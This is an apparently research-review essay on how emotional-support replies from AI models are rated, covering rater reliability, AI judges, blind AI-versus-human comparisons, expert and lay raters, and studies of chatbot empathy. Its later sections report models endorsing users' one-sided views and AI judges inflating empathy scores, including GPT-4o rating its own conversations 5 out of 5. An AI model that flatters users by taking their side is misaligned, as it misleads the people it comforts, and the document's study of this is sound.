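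The formula treats everything raters have in common as a real difference between the messages. Suppose raters all prefer long replies, but length is unrelated to quality. Let real quality have a variance of 1, the shared preference add 1, and each rater's own error add 2. The reliability of one rater is 0.50, because half of the total variance of 4 is common to all raters. With 25 raters, the formula gives a reliability of 0.96. But their average rating correlates only 0.69 with real quality, and even unlimited raters couldn't raise the correlation above 0.71.

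AI judges make it easy to collect many ratings of this kind. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used several language models to score emotional support conversations from 1 to 10. The noise was 0.095 between two runs of the same judge and 1.439 between different judges. Running one judge 100 times would therefore produce a very stable score, but another judge might well give a different one. Using different judges is better, as Huang and colleagues recommend, but different models can also make the same mistakes.

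### Why better replies lower reliability

As with the intraclass correlation, reliability is a share of the total variance, so it depends on the replies as well as on the raters:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

If the quality of the replies and the raters' error each have a variance of 1, a single rater's reliability is 0.50. If developers then improve the weakest models, so that all the replies are fairly good, the variance in quality might fall to 0.25. A rater who makes errors of the same size as before would then have a reliability of only 0.20 (0.25 / 1.25). By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take 12 raters instead of three.

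The effect is easy to see when ratings reach the top of the scale. In *ES-MemEval*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models remember and support 18 simulated users over many conversations. GPT-4o judged the conversations, and the team checked a sample of its scores against human ratings for Mistral-24B in two set-ups. The model received the user's full history in one, and the four most relevant past conversations, picked out by a search system, in the other.

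| Human ratings compared with GPT-4o's | Full history | Selected conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 70% | 86.7% |
| Average gap, in points | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.57 | 0.19 |

In the second set-up, GPT-4o's ratings were closer to the human ratings on both simple measures, yet kappa fell by two thirds. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, because people gave most conversations the highest score. That explanation is convincing, but their conclusion that GPT-4o captures "meaningful distinctions" in these conversations is less so. If people give nearly every conversation a 5, a judge that always answers 5 will also agree with them most of the time. Neither the low kappa nor the high agreement therefore shows how good a judge GPT-4o is.

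GPT-4o also took part as a supporter. In both set-ups, it gave its own conversations an average of 5.00 out of 5 for memory, personalisation and emotional support, so a model that understood the users better could not have scored higher.

One remedy is to have raters compare replies directly. Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *From "Help" to Helpful*, asked five counselling professionals and four AI systems to assess subject lines that 11 models had written for counselling emails. Ranking all 11 at once overwhelmed the assessors, so they first sorted the subject lines into good, fair and poor, then ranked them within each group. Ranking can separate two replies that would both get a 5. But a rater who sees no difference in substance still has to put one first, and may choose the longer or warmer one.

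### Certifying a model with imperfect labels

Imperfect raters can sometimes prove that a model is more accurate than they are. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how to do this by comparing two limits, without knowing any of the correct answers.

One is an upper limit on the raters' accuracy. If two raters are each right with probability p, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, they are both right at least p² of the time. They must agree at least that often, so:

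average rater's accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between raters)

Raters can also establish a lower limit on the model's accuracy, which is how often the model agrees with their combined answer. This limit relies on the assumption that when the combined answer is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to make the same mistake. If the model's lower limit is above the upper limit on the raters' accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average rater.

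If raters are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes, any two of them will agree on 68% of questions, which implies that their accuracy can't exceed 82.5%. A model that is right 90% of the time will agree with the majority of three such raters on 81.7% of questions, just too few to prove that it reads emotions better than they do. It will agree with the majority of five on 85.4%, which is enough if the sample is large enough. More raters help because the majority of a larger group is right more often.

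Xu and colleagues applied this method to published results on three language tasks.

| Task | Upper limit for the average person | Lower limit for the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review sentence positive or negative? | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| How positive is a film review sentence, in five grades? | 66.0% | 59.1% |

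The confidence score was 0.9999 for the second result but only 0.62 for the first, partly because the first had a smaller test set. On the five-grade task, the method could not show that any model beat people. The models may still have been better, but people agreed with one another too little for anyone to tell. Empathy ratings often use five-point scales too, and are at least as subjective as film reviews. Even a successful result would show only that the model was better than the average individual, not that it was better than a panel.

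Shared mistakes are a more serious obstacle. Suppose a model copied the majority answer of many raters like the earlier ones, who are fooled by the same 30% of questions. It would agree with the majority on every question, so its lower limit would be 100%, although it would be right only 70% of the time. There is reason to expect such mistakes in reading emotions, since Li and colleagues' readers often agreed on emotions that the author had not marked.

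Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on images with known answers. People picked the most common colour in 100 images and the most common shape in another 100. The assumptions held, but the mistakes people make when counting triangles are very different from those they make when reading grief. The researchers advise anyone using the method to collect a small set of examples with known answers first. With 200 such examples, they might find that the majority of raters was wrong on 40. The assumption would look reasonable if the model was right on 28 of those 40, but if it made the same mistake as the majority on 28, its agreement with the raters would be misleading.

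### Planted misreadings

Known answers also help show why raters fail to reward a better reply. Some raters cannot see the difference, some see it but let a warm style outweigh it, and some see it but value something else more. All of them might give the less perceptive reply a 5, so researchers could not tell the reason from the score alone.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by planting misreadings. Suppose the person left off the sister's guest list adds, "I probably should have called her after our fight," and tells the researchers, before anyone replies, that the feeling is mostly guilt. The accurate reply is, "I wonder if part of you feels guilty about not calling." The misreading is, "I wonder if part of you feels angry that she didn't call." The replies are otherwise identical. In a second pair, the misreading is also longer and warmer. Finally, the researchers show raters the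 first pair again and ask which reply gets the person's feelings wrong.

These made-up figures show the patterns to look for over many such messages:

| Rater | Prefers the accurate reply when style is the same | Prefers the accurate reply when the misreading is warmer | Identifies the misreading when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the difference | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Sees it, but style outweighs it | 85% | 35% | 85% |
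| Sees it, but thinks that naming guilt is unkind | 30% | 25% | 90% |

Each pattern calls for a different response. A rater who cannot see the difference needs to be trained or replaced with someone more perceptive. If style sways a rater, researchers can compare replies of similar length and warmth. A rater who thinks that naming guilt is unkind understands the writer's feelings but has a different view of what support is for. Treating that disagreement as noise would hide a choice that somebody has to make. Adding more raters of the same kind solves none of these problems, and a model trained on their ratings could learn whatever they mistakenly reward.

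The test can be short, since a rater who guesses on 20 pairs will identify 15 or more of the misreadings only about 2% of the time. Each message has to contain a clue, such as the missed call, or the test will penalise raters for missing something they couldn't have known. The misreadings also have to be about as subtle as the differences between real models. Researchers who invent the right answers can plant only errors they can notice themselves. Getting the answers from the people who wrote the messages avoids this limit, although writers can be mistaken about their own feelings.

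Huang and colleagues ran a related check on their AI judges, using synthetic models whose order on the scoring scales could be predicted from theory. The results matched 13 of 16 predictions, which is good evidence that the judges respond to at least some real differences. It is weaker evidence that they would detect a reply that had mistaken guilt for anger.

They also tried to separate the effect of poorly worded scales from that of weak judges. When they rewrote a scale so that judges could count specific features of a reply, disagreement among strong judges fell by 85%, but a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, barely improved. So better instructions can help a judge that can see the difference, but may do little for one that can't. Counting also carries a risk, because judges can agree closely on how many feelings a reply names without knowing whether the writer has any of them.

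### Recognising good support and producing it

However, raters may not need to read emotions as well as the model does. Recognising good support may be easier than producing it, just as people can enjoy a novel they could not have written. A rater might not think of guilt when reading the message, but see at once that it fits when a reply mentions it. The hard part is noticing the missed call, and once the reply points it out, the rater only has to look back and check.

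Kumar and colleagues' 2026 experiment gives this some support. Few participants wrote well by the AI judge's standards, but human raters tended to agree with the judge about which conversations were better.

But people can also fail to recognize a correct answer when they see it. The online adults in Schlegel and colleagues' study and the readers in Li and colleagues' study chose from lists that included the correct answers, and still often missed them. Checking an answer is much easier than finding it when each step can be verified, as in a mathematical proof, but a claim about someone's feelings often has no such steps. A confident misreading can also be supported by a line in the message and sound just as convincing as a correct one.

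Planted pairs can measure how much easier it is for raters to recognize an accurate reading of someone's emotions than to produce one. Raters first write down what they think the person feels, then choose between two equally persuasive replies, one accurate and one that misreads the person. If the person feels guilty, and 30% of raters name guilt unaided but 80% then choose the accurate reply, recognition is much easier than production, and these raters can usefully judge a model that reads people better than they do. If only half choose the accurate reply, they are doing no better than chance.

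The advantage should be greatest when the message contains evidence that a reader has overlooked, and should disappear when that evidence is missing. If the writer had never mentioned the missed call, a reply that asked about guilt might be right, but only the writer could recognise that.

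## Blind comparisons of AI and human support

Most studies that compare AI and human support have strangers rate the replies, rather than the person who wrote the original message. Researchers collect disclosures, which are short accounts of something good or bad that happened to someone, and get replies from people and from a model. The strangers then score each reply without being told whether a person or a model wrote it. According to APS Observer's *Teaching*, this was the most common design among the 23 studies that Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *AI-Generated Empathy*.

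Raters nearly always rate the AI replies higher. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* that all 19 effect sizes in the review favoured AI, with a pooled lead of about half a standard deviation. It is less clear what raters like about these replies and whether the same qualities would help the person who asked.

### AI replies against crisis responders

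*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 online participants. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. They wrote ten first-person accounts, five of good experiences and five of bad ones. For each account, participants read one reply by a person and one by an early-2024 version of GPT-4. Participants rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how much it reflected the emotional state in the account, how compassionate it was and how impersonal it was. The compassion score was the average of the three ratings, with the impersonal rating reversed. Participants then chose the better reply.

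For the human replies in the first two experiments, ten online workers each answered all ten accounts, and seven graduate students and research assistants picked the five best writers. In the other two experiments, the writers were five crisis responders, volunteers trained by a Toronto helpline organisation to take calls from people in distress.

| Experiment | Human writers | Raters | AI's lead in compassion, source hidden | AI's lead in compassion, source disclosed | Preference for AI (d) |
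|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Screened online workers | 54 | 0.58 | Not tested | 0.68 |
| 2 | Screened online workers | 197 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Crisis responders | 247 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Crisis responders | 58 | Not tested | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The last column gives Cohen's d, which here is the distance between the average rater's choices and an even split, divided by the standard deviation between raters. When the source was hidden, raters chose the AI reply over the screened workers' replies 68% of the time and over the crisis responders' 74% of the time. For compassion in the first experiment, d was 0.73. If raters' individual differences follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of raters gave the AI replies a higher average rating.

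When Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared crisis responders with online workers directly, raters found the online workers no less compassionate and preferred neither group. The responders are volunteers who train for telephone calls, in which they can ask questions and use their voices, so their skill may not carry over to a single written message. Or the training may have improved their replies in ways that lay raters don't notice or don't value. That would be a more serious problem for the design, because raters who miss the effect of training could also miss important differences between models. Expert ratings of the same replies would help to show which explanation is right.

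There were also only five volunteers, and all 305 raters in the last two experiments judged replies from that group. Adding raters makes the average rating more precise, but it doesn't show how other volunteers would have done.

One of the three rating questions asked whether the reply reflected the emotional state in the account. Nobody had actually felt the emotions in these accounts, so raters could compare a reply only with their own reading, which makes the question a weaker test of emotion perception than it appears.

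### What raters reward

In the fourth experiment, raters also scored how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. The AI replies scored higher on all three, with the largest gap in caring (3.24 against 2.69). These scores statistically accounted for part of the AI's lead in compassion. This is weak evidence that these qualities caused the lead, because the same people gave both sets of scores, and anyone who liked a reply would probably have rated it higher on everything. The validation scale also covers agreement, so a reply could score higher for agreeing with the person.

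Experiments that change one feature of a message are more informative. University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies that researchers at Manchester and Durham published in the journal *Emotion*. The 1,233 participants considered everyday troubles, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. The researchers compared messages from ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with messages from people. When the situation involved anger or fear, participants found the AI messages more supportive and felt more positive after reading them. When it involved sadness, AI and human messages worked equally well.

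The researchers then added or removed sentences that acknowledged the feeling, such as "I totally understand why you feel sad", but this made no difference to how helpful the messages were. Specific, practical suggestions did improve how people felt, whether a person or a model had written them. Belén López-Pérez, one of the researchers, says that a person might suggest a walk or a cup of tea, while a chatbot tends to go further and describe a breathing technique or a particular way to rethink the event. It is a guess, but this might also explain the result for sadness, since people can often do less about a loss than about a quarrel.

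An earlier preprint of this work, *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, concludes that the AI advantage "seems to be limited to" such practical tactics. Its test of acknowledgement had only 196 participants, so it could have missed a small effect. But a separate project had a similar result. *What Makes an LLM Response Read as Empathic?* describes training a model to reflect people's feelings more explicitly. The model's scores on automatic measures of empathy rose, but human raters showed no reliable preference for the new replies.

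If raters reward practical guidance, their ratings conflict with the professional norm against unsolicited advice. An expert who applies that norm could score a chatbot's reply lower for the same suggestions that a lay rater finds useful.

### The template in AI replies

Gueorguieva and colleagues studied the wording of 593 replies to 101 Reddit posts. Freelancers with a background in psychology wrote 290 of the replies, and three models wrote the rest. The researchers defined ten tactics: expressing emotion, encouraging the person, validating feelings, giving information, paraphrasing, reappraisal (offering another way to see the event), sharing one's own experience, giving advice, offering help and asking questions. Annotators marked the phrases that used each tactic, and other people rated the replies for empathy.

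Most of the AI replies followed one template. They opened by paraphrasing the post and validating the feeling, perhaps with "I'm so sorry to hear that" or a word of encouragement. They then alternated advice or information with more reassurance. For example, one person wrote that a video game was driving them to rage and self-harm. GPT-4 Turbo replied that it was sorry, restated the problem, called the passion understandable, gave six numbered strategies and ended by telling the person they weren't alone.

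| Writer | Average length in words | Average empathy rating (out of 5) | Replies that fit the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 234 | 3.71 | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 4.18 | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 4.14 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 4.20 | 90% |

The team had built the template from these replies, so it was bound to fit them fairly well. A better test was a second set of replies to 1,000 posts, in which the team used a model to mark the tactics. The template fitted 69% of the replies from GPT-4o, 83% from Llama 3.3 and 60% from Qwen3, but only 6% of the top-rated Reddit comments on the same posts. The drop from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 suggests that the pattern can change between generations, and all six models are now old.

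The template is looser than it sounds, because it allows seven of the ten tactics and lets a reply repeat them. It mostly rules out replies that start some other way, or that bring in the supporter's own experience, an offer of help or a question early on. In the second set, 68% of the Reddit commenters shared their own experience, which probably explains much of their low figure. None of the models in the first set did so.

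The models in the first set also rarely asked questions, doing so in 1% to 11% of their replies. Questions serve little purpose in a single-message comparison because nobody will answer them.

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that AI replies score well because people like the template. The figures in the table fit that explanation, but the models' replies may differ from the freelancers' in other ways, such as fluency or tact. A more direct test would compare ratings of the freelancers' replies that fit the template with ratings of those that didn't.

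### Length, effort and the choice of human writers

A simpler explanation is that AI replies are longer, which can make them look more caring. In an early comparison using questions from a Reddit medical forum, ChatGPT's answers were significantly longer than the physicians'. Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) report in *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* that ChatGPT scored 1.5 points higher for empathy in that comparison, on a five-point scale. They note that the physicians were answering in their spare time and may have been trying to inform people rather than comfort them.

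Lee and colleagues asked a research assistant with psychology training to write caring replies of 100 to 150 words to 15 Reddit posts. They gave the models the same limits, and raters still found the models' replies more empathic. One person wrote all the human replies, so the result is weak evidence about people in general. But Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 also outscored Gueorguieva and colleagues' freelancers with much shorter replies. Length may add to the AI's lead in some studies, but it isn't necessary for that lead.

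*Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing* describes four studies of reappraisal with 3,740 participants in total. In the first, raters judged GPT-4's reappraisals to be better than those of trained people. In the second, the researchers offered people incentives to write better ones. The writers spent longer on the task, but the gap didn't shrink, which suggests that lack of effort doesn't explain it. GPT-4 also did better in a live version, in which participants described upsetting situations of their own to a person or to the model.

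These results make laziness an unlikely explanation for reappraisal, at least among strangers. They don't show how well a friend would do. Much of a friend's effort goes into things that no incentive can produce in a short writing task, such as remembering last year's quarrel or phoning the next day.

The size of the AI's lead also depends heavily on the comparison. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants rated replies on seven-point scales. In one study, participants imagined themselves in painful situations, and undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies. The AI led by 0.83 points on empathy. In another, the human replies came from Ovsyannikova and colleagues' screened workers and crisis responders, and the lead fell to 0.18. Better human replies may not account for the whole drop,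 because half the situations in that study were happy, and Ovsyannikova and colleagues had found smaller AI leads in happy situations.

In Wenger and colleagues' last study, participants described situations from their own lives, and ordinary online workers wrote the human replies. The AI's lead was only 0.26 points, even though nobody had screened these workers for talent. Each worker also wrote to a single real person, whereas each research assistant had written 40 replies to imaginary people. Fatigue and boredom could explain part of the AI's larger lead over the research assistants, although extra effort didn't help in the reappraisal study.

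How researchers display the replies may also matter. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, raters saw each human reply paired with an AI reply. Even when raters knew the sources, the AI replies scored 0.27 to 0.50 points higher on a five-point scale. Wenger and colleagues' participants read one reply at a time, and the AI's lead over writers from the same pool was smaller, even though the scale was longer. This is only a hint that display matters, because the participants and questions also differed. But a plain human reply may well seem weaker beside a polished one than it does alone, and people in distress don't usually see two replies side by side.

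The psychologist Mark Thornton told the Association for Psychological Science that AI empathy resembles the "wisdom of the crowd", in which the average of many independent guesses beats most of the individual guesses. A model learns from an enormous number of human messages, so its replies may lack the blunders that any one person makes. That would be another reason to expect a model to outscore a single person. A fairer comparison would use a reply that several people had drafted and corrected together.

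### When people know the source

People rate a message lower when they believe AI wrote it. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, showed this in nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described their own emotional situations and received AI-written replies, some labelled as human and others as AI. They found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The effect held across different reply lengths, delays and models. It came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them.

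Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected that the supposed human had used AI. That finding is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't control who became suspicious. The suspicion may have lowered the ratings, or replies that seemed cold may have made people suspect AI.

The penalty for being labeled as AI doesn't always cancel the AI's advantage. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' second and third experiments, disclosing the source cut the AI's lead in compassion by more than half, but the AI stayed ahead. GPT-4 also kept its lead in the reappraisal project when participants saw an AI label. However, Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which human and AI replies made people feel equally heard when both were accurately labeled.

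*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes an explanation other than prejudice for why people rate the same words lower when they know an AI wrote them. When a person responds with empathy, the recipient learns something about how close the two of them are and whether that person will be there in future. A message that took no effort to produce carries much less of that information. If this is right, hiding the source removes part of what recipients reasonably care about. Chatbot users normally know they are talking to an AI, so ratings made with the source disclosed are closer to their situation.

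Hiding the source doesn't always work. According to Durham University's account of the studies in *Emotion*, many participants correctly identified the source of the messages. If people who recognise a chatbot mark it down, supposedly blind comparisons will understate how much they like its wording. But the Manchester and Durham team found no sign that recognising the source reduced the benefit in the studies where AI messages did better.

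### Rating the AI higher but choosing a human

Wenger and colleagues also measured which source people wanted. In the first three studies, participants repeatedly chose between two decks of cards, labelled "HUMAN" and "AI", and received a reply that really came from that source. In the fourth, they chose a source for each of six situations from their own lives and later received replies to one or two of them. Participants chose the human between 57% and 62% of the time, depending on the study. They still rated the AI replies as more empathic and said those replies made them feel more heard.

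The preference for humans was fairly mild and varied between people. In the first study, 61% of participants chose the human on most trials, and 25% chose the AI on most. Participants had almost nothing to lose by choosing either deck, so some may have tried both out of curiosity. The preference looks stronger when people have to wait for a human. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants in Rubin and colleagues' research were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply even though a chatbot would have answered immediately.

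Participants gave higher empathy ratings to replies that seemed to have taken more effort, and in all four studies they thought the AI replies had taken more. This does not fit the expectation that people would choose humans because human empathy takes effort. Wenger and colleagues suggest that some people may have answered as if the AI were human. Participants may also have judged effort from the text, where detail and polish look like hard work.

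The humans in these experiments were strangers whom the participants would never meet, so the value of a lasting relationship can't easily explain these choices either. Cameron says in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that people might accept less skilful empathy from someone who knows them well. People may be extending to strangers a habit that makes sense with friends, or they may distrust AI more generally. Wenger and colleagues note that people also avoid AI advice on other matters, such as moral dilemmas.

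A developer who looked only at ratings would conclude that AI serves people better than humans do, but would conclude the opposite from choices alone. A rating reflects how someone judged a message after reading it, while a choice also depends on whom that person wants to hear from. Neither measures which source helped the person more.

### Beyond a single message

Blind comparisons have established that strangers tend to find a single AI message more empathic than a single message from a human stranger. Another study of the same kind would add little. A more useful study would use disclosures from real people who had first told the researchers what they felt, and would plant misreadings in some of the replies, because a reply can follow the template for empathic replies perfectly and still misread the person.

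Repeated use is also largely untested. Most of Ovsyannikova and colleagues' raters read ten AI replies in one sitting and still preferred them on average, so a little repetition doesn't remove the preference. But those replies went to different fictional characters, whereas someone who confides in a chatbot every week gets the same template in answer to their own problems. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect its cadence to become noticeable after several conversations, although a model that remembers its user might adapt. They also wonder whether people will come to expect the template from one another. Researchers could test whether the cadence becomes noticeable by showing raters, or preferably recipients, a series of replies from the same supporter to the same person.

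It is just as unclear how long any benefit lasts. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) studied emotional support after minor everyday troubles and measured its effects immediately afterwards. They say they don't know how long the effects last or whether the findings extend to more serious problems. A practical suggestion may get a high rating because it sounds useful, but its actual usefulness depends on whether the person tries it and what happens next. To find that out, researchers need randomised trials that follow people for weeks or months.

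## Lay raters, trained raters and AI judges on the same messages

Most blind comparisons of AI and human support rely on lay raters. Researchers can test whether experts and AI judges would reach the same conclusions by having them score the same messages.

### Two hundred conversations and 21 questions

In a 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations from each of four collections: short chats between online workers, Reddit posts with a reply, written replies to personal stories, and longer chats about problems at work. People wrote all the supportive replies. Each collection had its own questions, 21 across the four, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions or gave unsolicited advice.

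Two senior communication professors and a junior scholar, all coauthors of the study, answered every question. One to 11 lay raters had scored each conversation. The main AI judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave similar results.

Across the 21 questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts. It was 0.60 between the AI judge and the experts' median score, and 0.33 between the lay raters and the experts' median score. (The discussion in the preprint gives the last figure as 0.20, but the values in its own table have a median of 0.33.)

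Lay raters also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and this difference alone lowers kappa. If lay raters scored every reply exactly one point higher than the experts did, and the scores had a standard deviation of one point, weighted kappa would be only 0.67 even though both groups ranked the replies identically. Some of the gap may therefore come from how lay raters use the scale rather than from an inability to tell better replies from worse ones. Lay people could tell them apart in the later experiment by Kumar and colleagues.

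The AI judge also had more guidance than the lay raters, most of whom had little or no training. Its prompt contained a long guide to empathic communication, written by the researchers, and three sample conversations with experts' scores. The study therefore shows that a model given detailed guidance agrees with these experts more closely than lay raters with little guidance do.

Kumar and colleagues argue that training doesn't close the gap with experts. The people who rated the Reddit replies had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings, and still fell short of the experts on whether a reply explored the person's feelings. But on the other two questions about those replies, the trained raters agreed with the experts' median more than the experts agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.70 versus 0.53 for warmth, and 0.37 versus 0.29 for communicating understanding).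 Training may therefore help more than the study suggests, although the simpler three-point scale used for the Reddit questions may also have raised agreement.

### Visible behaviour and understanding

In one of the workplace chats, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different..." The experts marked this as dismissing the other person's emotions, because it treats a personal trouble as something everyone has. One lay rater agreed. Three others took it as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, and showing understanding. Kumar and colleagues suspect that lay raters give credit for kind intentions ("it's the thought that counts"), while experts score the words. That explanation fits the example, since the supporter may well have meant to express solidarity, but the study didn't test it.

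At least one lay rater found validation or understanding in 48% of the workplace chats that the experts found dismissive. No two experts disagreed in this way. The comparison slightly favours the experts, because there were only three of them, while some chats had up to 11 lay raters, any one of whom could dissent.

The experts and the lay rater differed in degree over a Reddit reply to a lonely person that included the question "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts called this a weak attempt to explore the person's feelings because it left supporting them to somebody else. The lay rater gave it the highest score. When asked which words communicated understanding, the experts chose "Being alone is difficult", while the lay rater chose "I reconnected with an old friend", which is about the person replying.

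Experts agreed best about behaviour that anyone can point to in the text, as these weighted kappas show:

| What the question asks about | Experts with each other | AI judge with experts | Lay raters with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving practical support | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
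| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Communicating an understanding of feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Raters can easily see whether a reply contains a question mark or a piece of advice, but their judgment of whether it communicates understanding depends partly on what they think the person feels, and experts can reasonably differ about that. Of the 21 questions, even those about understanding mostly concern technique, and none directly addresses whether the supporter was right about the feeling.

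The experts did agree fairly well, at 0.60, on how far a reply would make the person feel understood. But this was one of nine questions about the same replies, and the experts' answers to eight of them overlapped so much that at least 90% of the variation in each was predictable from the others. They seem to have formed one general impression and used it to answer several questions, including whether the person would feel "validated", "accepted" and "seen". Those questions make up more than a third of the 21, so they strongly affect the overall medians. They also explain much of the lay raters' poor results, with kappas between 0.14 and 0.20 on the six that ask how the person would feel. The lay raters may not have been the ones in error there, since their scores were closer than the experts' to the recipients' own.

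The AI judges agreed poorly with the experts on whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions. Across three models and two ways of prompting, kappa never rose above 0.17. This is a serious weakness in a judge of emotional support, because dismissing someone's feelings is one of the failures a developer would most want to catch.

### Comfort that takes sides

None of the 21 questions covers endorsement either. In Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026), Matthew Groh, a co-author of the study, gives the example of a model that avoids a hard truth by saying, "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you." Groh thinks models still have to learn from experts when to confront someone.

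In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice this kind of agreement. They had GPT-5.6 answer each of 2,991 Reddit posts three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two AI judges then scored the replies for soothing, reframing and endorsement. Under the rubric, "They clearly don't respect you" is endorsement because it states another person's attitude as fact, but "So from where you're standing, it felt deliberate" is not, because it presents the interpretation as the poster's own.

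| Change from the default reply, in standard deviations | As a friend | As a therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsement | +0.21 | −0.10 |

The friend and therapist roles both made the replies more comforting, but the friend role made them take the writer's side more often and the therapist role less often. The friend's extra endorsement came mainly from agreeing with the writer's explanations and moral judgments, not from more heated language, which makes it harder to spot. Writers who vented also got more endorsement than those who asked for advice.

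In the lay study, 94 American adults each read one of 30 posts and its three replies, without knowing which instructions had produced which reply. Each of the 90 replies therefore had about three lay ratings. Two clinically trained annotators from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the same replies. Chi and colleagues checked how often a majority of the lay raters agreed with the two annotators about whether a behaviour was present.

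| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters found the behaviour when both experts had | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Lay raters found it absent when both experts had | 59% | 80% | 86% |
| Intraclass correlation for one lay rater | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Weighted kappa between the two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

Lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked, even though these should have been the clearest cases and the raters had instructions to look for them. But they often marked soothing where the experts found none, which is consistent with the generous ratings from Kumar and colleagues' lay raters.

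With only 30 instances, though, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%, so endorsement may be no harder to notice than reframing. Each instance is one of three kinds of endorsement in one reply, so a single reply could supply up to three of the 30. The experts also had trouble with endorsement. Their kappa was 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so their agreement might have been close to chance or quite good.

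The rubric may cause part of the difficulty. Raters first decide whether a reply states as fact something about other people's motives or how things will turn out. If it does, they score the severity from 1 to 4. But the rubric defines a severity of 1 as "no endorsement", which can't be true of a reply that has reached the scoring step. Two careful raters could handle that contradiction differently.

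It is also unclear whether the lay raters shared a blind spot or were just inconsistent. An intraclass correlation of 0.08 for one rater gives the average of three raters a reliability of about 0.21, by the Spearman–Brown formula. An average that unreliable can't correlate above about 0.45 with anything. The lay average had a kappa of 0.41 with the experts' average, which is close to that limit, so inconsistency alone could explain why agreement wasn't higher. If so, the average of 25 lay raters would have a reliability of 0.68 and might detect endorsement fairly well, but not if many of them made the same mistake. Three ratings per reply are too few to tell which is the case.

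Lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. The default replies averaged 2.73. Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat any difference under half a point as negligible, and the confidence interval fell well within that margin. They conclude that replies with similar helpfulness ratings can still differ in endorsement.

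That conclusion is probably right, but the test was indirect. In the full set of replies, the two roles differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations in endorsement, and each kind of endorsement appeared in fewer than half of the replies, so even raters who disliked endorsement might have given the two roles similar average ratings. A more informative comparison would be between the helpfulness ratings of replies that both experts marked as endorsing and those of replies that neither did.

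### Where AI judges score too generously

AI judges seem like a cheap substitute for experts, so it matters where their scores are wrong. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* using MentalAlign-70k, a set of 1,000 messages from counselling datasets, each with one human reply and nine model replies. Three experts with psychiatric training and four AI judges scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Every AI judge rated empathy more generously than the experts did.

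| AI judge | Experts' average for empathy | Judge's average for empathy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 3.99 | 4.57 | +0.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.05 | 4.69 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.99 | 4.70 | +0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.96 | 4.78 | +0.82 |

The experts' averages vary slightly because Badawi and colleagues left out each judge's scores for its own model family. The judges' ratings of how informative a reply was were much closer to the experts', with differences between −0.14 and +0.46.

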